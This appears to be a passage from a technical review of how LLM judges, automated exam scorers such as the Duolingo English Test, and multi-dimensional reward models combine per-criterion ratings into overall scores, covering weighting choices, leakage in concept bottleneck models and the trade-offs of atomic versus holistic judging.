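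The judge may also answer that it cannot assess a criterion. Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the judge marks the first as met, the second as unmet and the third as impossible to assess. The score is 3/5 = 0.6 if the software skips the third criterion and 3/6 = 0.5 if the software counts that criterion as zero. A reader who doesn't know which rule applies can't reproduce the score.

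People sometimes grade by formula too. In one set of chemistry exams, teaching assistants had marked each answer against yes-or-no criteria. The data did not include the weights, so Rao and Callison-Burch estimated them by regression. For three of the four questions, $R^2$ was at least 0.985 and the weights were close to whole numbers. The assistants were probably adding up points, because grading by general impression could also produce a high $R^2$ but would be unlikely to produce whole-number weights.

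Even when dimension scores determine the overall score by design, a score labelled "grammar" may not measure grammar. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, inserting a factual conflict into a text lowered the average of GPT-3.5's ten dimension scores by 3.03 points. Five of those dimensions concerned only the writing and should not have changed, but they fell by 2.80 points on average, which accounted for 1.40 points, or 46%, of the total fall. If the overall score had been calculated as this average, its breakdown would have been faithful to the calculation but would still have attributed nearly half of the fall to the writing.

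A dimension score can also fail to measure the quality it is named for. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash assess 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, with a separate call for each criterion. On the criterion for response length, the judge identified 70% of the responses that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too long. If a formula used this rating to penalise long-windedness, the rating would be a faithful explanation of the score even though it missed most of the overlong responses.

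### The Duolingo English Test

The Duolingo English Test is an online exam that many universities accept as proof of English proficiency. AI scores all the answers. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026) lists four criteria for writing: content, discourse coherence, grammar, and lexis (vocabulary). Speaking tasks add fluency and pronunciation. Duolingo's researchers call these dimensions subconstructs.

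*Scoring Writing & Speaking on the Duolingo English Test*, a 2026 report by Madnani, Mulcaire and Cai, describes the test's scoring system. According to Huang and colleagues, the system calculates several features for each subconstruct, some of them with language models. Each language-model feature can affect the score only through a single subconstruct, so Duolingo can measure how much each subconstruct contributed. Madnani and colleagues object to scoring directly with deep learning because it "cedes both control and verifiability".

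In its technical manual, Duolingo (2025) gives an example feature for each subconstruct:

| Subconstruct | Example feature |
|---|---|
| Content | Similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the response |
| Discourse coherence | A rating from 0 to 6 by a language model fine-tuned on expert ratings |
| Lexis | Share of words at an advanced level (C1 or above) |
| Grammar | Average depth of the sentences' grammatical structure |

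The grammar feature shows that a label can be broader than what its feature measures. The feature measures depth, so a sentence with many nested clauses scores higher than a simpler, correct one, even if it contains errors. Other features presumably measure errors, since the grammar subconstruct also covers them.

The language model that rates coherence reads the response itself, so it could lower the rating because of spelling mistakes. Using the rating for only one subconstruct limits the effect on the total score. If coherence had a quarter of the weight, a one-point error in the coherence score would change the total by only 0.25 points. But the rating could still reflect features of the response other than coherence.

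Duolingo's manual argues that its scorers assess the same subconstructs as human raters and weight them equally. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.85 between automated and human writing scores, compared with 0.87 between human raters. This is good evidence that the scores are accurate, but weak evidence about the weights. John and Edwards noted that almost any weights produce similar totals when the dimensions are positively correlated. The BERT scorer in Wang and colleagues' study also agreed well with human graders, although it almost ignored sentence order. Duolingo's guide for teachers is more cautious, saying that the AI uses many language features as clues to ability rather than judging writing as a human rater does.

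The test also has a second, simpler formula, in which the overall score is the average of four subscores, rounded to a multiple of 5. In the guide's example, a test taker with 90 for listening, 100 for speaking, 110 for reading and 120 for writing gets 105. The subscores cover whole skills rather than rubric dimensions, but the same questions apply to them.

In one task, test takers write a summary of a conversation. Duolingo grades it on the writing criteria but counts it towards both the writing and the listening subscores, so a test taker's written grammar can apparently affect their listening subscore. This is deliberate, and reasonable if writing a summary is a good test of understanding, but readers can't tell from the label "listening" that the subscore includes a writing task.

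Duolingo also checked whether each subscore adds information beyond the overall score. It estimated how well the subscore and the overall score each predict a test taker's true subscore (the subscore without measurement error), on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction.

| Subscore | Predicted from the subscore itself | Predicted from the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Listening | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Reading | 0.90 | 0.95 |
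| Speaking | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Writing | 0.93 | 0.97 |

For three of the four skills that Duolingo scores, all except speaking, the overall score is a better guide to the skill than the skill's own subscore, partly because the overall score is so reliable. Duolingo still reports all four subscores to meet users' wishes and government requirements, and it tells users about this limitation.

An explanation can therefore be exactly faithful and still be a poor diagnosis. In the guide's example, listening is the lowest subscore, so it lowered the average. But the typical measurement error is 8.7 points for listening and 5.7 for speaking. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two subscores has a typical error of about 10 points, which is as large as the difference. The test taker may not be worse at listening than at speaking.

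### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Machine-learning researchers call a model with this structure a concept bottleneck model, after a 2020 paper by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues. One of their models rated features of a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs, and predicted the severity of arthritis from those ratings alone. A doctor who disagreed with a rating could correct it and see the new prediction.

A dimension's rating in such a model can carry information about things other than that dimension, a problem known as leakage. Suppose an essay scorer has one dimension, grammar. It outputs the probability $p$ that the grammar is good enough to pass, and the overall score is $1 + 4p$.

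| Essay | Correct verdict on grammar | Probability of a pass | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good grammar, long | Pass | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Good grammar, short | Pass | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Poor grammar, long | Fail | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Poor grammar, short | Fail | 0.1 | 1.4 |

If a probability above 0.5 counts as a pass, the grammar verdict is right for all four essays. But length changes the overall score by 1.2 points, compared with 2.0 points for grammar. The scorer has no dimension for length, so length affects the overall score through the grammar rating.

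Leakage can easily arise when developers train the ratings and the formula together. A common approach is to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{overall}} + \lambda \sum_{j} L_j$$

where $L_{\text{overall}}$ is the error in the overall score, $L_j$ is the error in dimension $j$ and $\lambda$ sets how much the dimension errors count. If human graders favour long essays, the model can reduce $L_{\text{overall}}$ by hiding length in the grammar probability, at little cost to $L_j$ as long as $\lambda$ is small.

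Training the ratings first, without the overall score, removes this incentive. However, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found that ratings can still contain extra information and that the obvious remedies don't fully work. One remedy is to round each probability to a verdict before using the formula. In the example, both essays with good grammar would then get 5 and both with poor grammar would get 1, so length would have no effect. But the scorer could no longer distinguish passable from excellent grammar, and length could still change the verdict on a borderline essay.

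To detect the leak, a tester has to edit the text. Lengthening the short, well-written essay without changing the quality of its grammar would raise its "grammar" probability from 0.6 to 0.9. Setting that probability to 0.9 directly would not reveal the leak, because the overall score would rise to 4.6, as the formula requires.

When an LLM judge is prompted to rate each dimension, no training process rewards it for encoding length in its grammar score. The grammar score can still reflect length through the halo effect, where a judge's overall impression of a text influences its rating of each dimension. In Sunkavalli's data, about half of the halo effect remained when judges rated each dimension in a separate call.

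### Reward models with several named dimensions

Reward models can use the same structure. ArmoRM, released in 2024, is an early case. It rates a chatbot's response on 19 dimensions, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combines the ratings with weights that depend on the user's prompt $q$:

$$r(q, a) = \sum_{j} w_j(q)\, s_j(q, a)$$

Here $a$ is the response, $s_j$ is its score on dimension $j$ and $w_j(q)$ is the weight that a small neural network assigns to that dimension after processing the prompt. ArmoRM's developers also addressed a form of leakage, in which longer responses tended to score higher on dimensions other than verbosity. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores. This removes only part of the effect of length if that effect is not proportional to the verbosity score.

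Weights that depend on the prompt make sense, because correctness matters more in code than in a story. They also complicate the explanation. Suppose two responses, one to a coding question and one to a request for a story, both score 2 for correctness and 4 for style:

| Prompt | Weight on correctness | Weight on style | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding question | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Story | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

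When responses to two prompts have identical dimension scores but different rewards, the scores alone can't explain the difference. A reader also needs the weights for each prompt. With them, the reader can calculate how much correctness contributed to each reward, but can't tell why it was given a weight of, say, 0.8, because the network that sets the weights is unexplained.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt are easier. Both responses have the same weights, so the difference in reward splits exactly into one part for each dimension:

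$$r(q, a) - r(q, b) = \sum_j w_j(q)\,\big[s_j(q, a) - s_j(q, b)\big]$$

This works only because the weights don't depend on the response. If the network also took the response as input, it could set the weights to match an overall impression. With dimension scores of 2 and 4, it could produce any reward from 2 to 4. The formula would still hold, but the dimension scores would restrict the result very little.

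Rubric-based rewards now often give each prompt its own rubric, which makes the dependence on the prompt visible. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics work this way, and so does ResearcherBench, a test of AI research assistants that Rao and Callison-Burch used. Its 65 questions have 931 yes-or-no criteria, about 14 per question. Researchers in AI gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 3, and readers can see every weight.

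Even with published weights, the score depends on the judge, which decides which criteria an answer meets. On ResearcherBench, the answers from OpenAI's DeepResearch averaged 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash, under the same rubrics and formula. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of criteria. Each score is completely faithful to its judge's verdicts, but either at least one judge made many mistakes or the criteria can be interpreted in more than one way.

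### What separate judgments cost

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares rating each criterion in a separate call with whole-rubric judging, in which the judge reads all the criteria at once and returns a verdict on each. Three fast, inexpensive LLM judges rated 5,003 text-criterion pairs both ways. Separate calls multiplied the number of requests by the number of criteria but raised the cost by a much smaller factor.

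The study's main conclusions were the same in both modes, including that the judges agreed more with one another than with human labels on criteria with several levels. Separate calls therefore don't guarantee that a dimension score matches human judgment. When the three LLM judges rated essays by English learners one criterion at a time, they chose the human level for only 14% to 30% of ratings. An individual human rater matched the average of the others 51% of the time. The LLM judges tended to give lower ratings than people did, so part of the gap may reflect a stricter standard rather than a failure to recognise the quality being rated.

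The study also tested decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and no written reasons. They judge a whole rubric in one request at a small fraction of the LLM judges' cost, often with similar accuracy. Using their probabilities directly in a formula is convenient but can allow the kind of leakage in the grammar example, so the study converted them to definite answers.

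Breaking a judgment into parts can also reduce accuracy if the parts leave something out. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) asked LLM judges whether a reference text fully supported, partly supported or did not support an answer. An answer that left out some of the reference counted as partly supported. The paper compared four prompts with a similar level of detail. The first told the judge to split the answer into claims and check each against the reference. The second told it to split the reference into claims and check that the answer covered each one. The third asked for both, and the fourth gave a rubric and told the judge not to split anything.

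The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy on 400 answers from each of three question sets, and the average number of tokens it used on ASQA.

| Prompt | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI | Tokens, ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% | 475 |
| Split the reference | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% | 526 |
| Split both | 98.0% | 80.3% | 98.8% | 701 |
| Whole judgment | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% | 410 |

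Splitting the answer did badly on ASQA because half of the answers were incomplete. Zhang created the incomplete answers by keeping only the first half of the correct material, so every claim in an incomplete answer could be correct. A judge that checks only those claims has no way to record what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer, compared with 87% when it split the reference. Splitting both was less accurate than splitting the reference alone.

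The ranking depends on how strictly the labels treat omissions. Zhang labelled 60 ASQA answers by hand to a looser standard. On these, every judge was slightly more accurate when assessing the answer in parts than as a whole, the reverse of the main result.

The experiment tests formula-based scoring only indirectly. The parts were factual claims rather than rubric dimensions, each judge did everything in a single call, and no formula connected the claims to the verdict. The requested output also put the verdict before the list of claims, so the written lists could hardly have determined the verdict.

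However, a formula would make the failure on incomplete answers worse. A judge that gives its own verdict can still detect an omission that isn't on its list, as GPT-4.1 did in 16% of cases, but a formula that only counted unsupported claims would miss every omission. Similarly, if an essay rubric has no dimension for originality, a formula-based score can reward originality only through leakage. A judge's single overall rating can reflect qualities that the rubric leaves out. This makes the rating hard to explain, but it may also be part of why Gunjal and colleagues got their best training results with such ratings.

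### Requiring evidence for each decision

A formula doesn't show where the dimension scores come from. RULERS, a 2026 framework for LLM judges, addresses this by requiring cited evidence for each decision. Rao and Callison-Burch similarly prompt for a short explanation that cites evidence with every verdict.

A reader can then check each decision against the text, and software can reject a quotation that doesn't appear there. Neither check tests whether the quoted passage led to the decision. The judge may decide that an essay meets a criterion and only then look for a passage to cite, as Talsania and colleagues suspect human tutors do. Fixing the evidence before scoring, as Tapwal and colleagues do with locked notes, prevents the judge from adding quotations after the score, but it could still choose them to fit a judgment it has already made.

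Deleting the cited passage, as Bueno and colleagues did with transcripts, would test whether it affected the judge's decision. Suppose a judge decides that an essay uses evidence well and cites one sentence about a survey. If the judge relied on that sentence, deleting it should reverse the decision, unless another passage also supports it.

The formula then gives the effect on the overall score. If the criterion has a weight of 2 out of a total of 10, reversing the decision lowers the score by 0.2, provided the judge's other decisions stay the same. Those decisions could change even if each criterion is judged in a separate call, because every call uses the edited essay. For example, deleting the sentence about the survey could also change the judge's decision on organisation.
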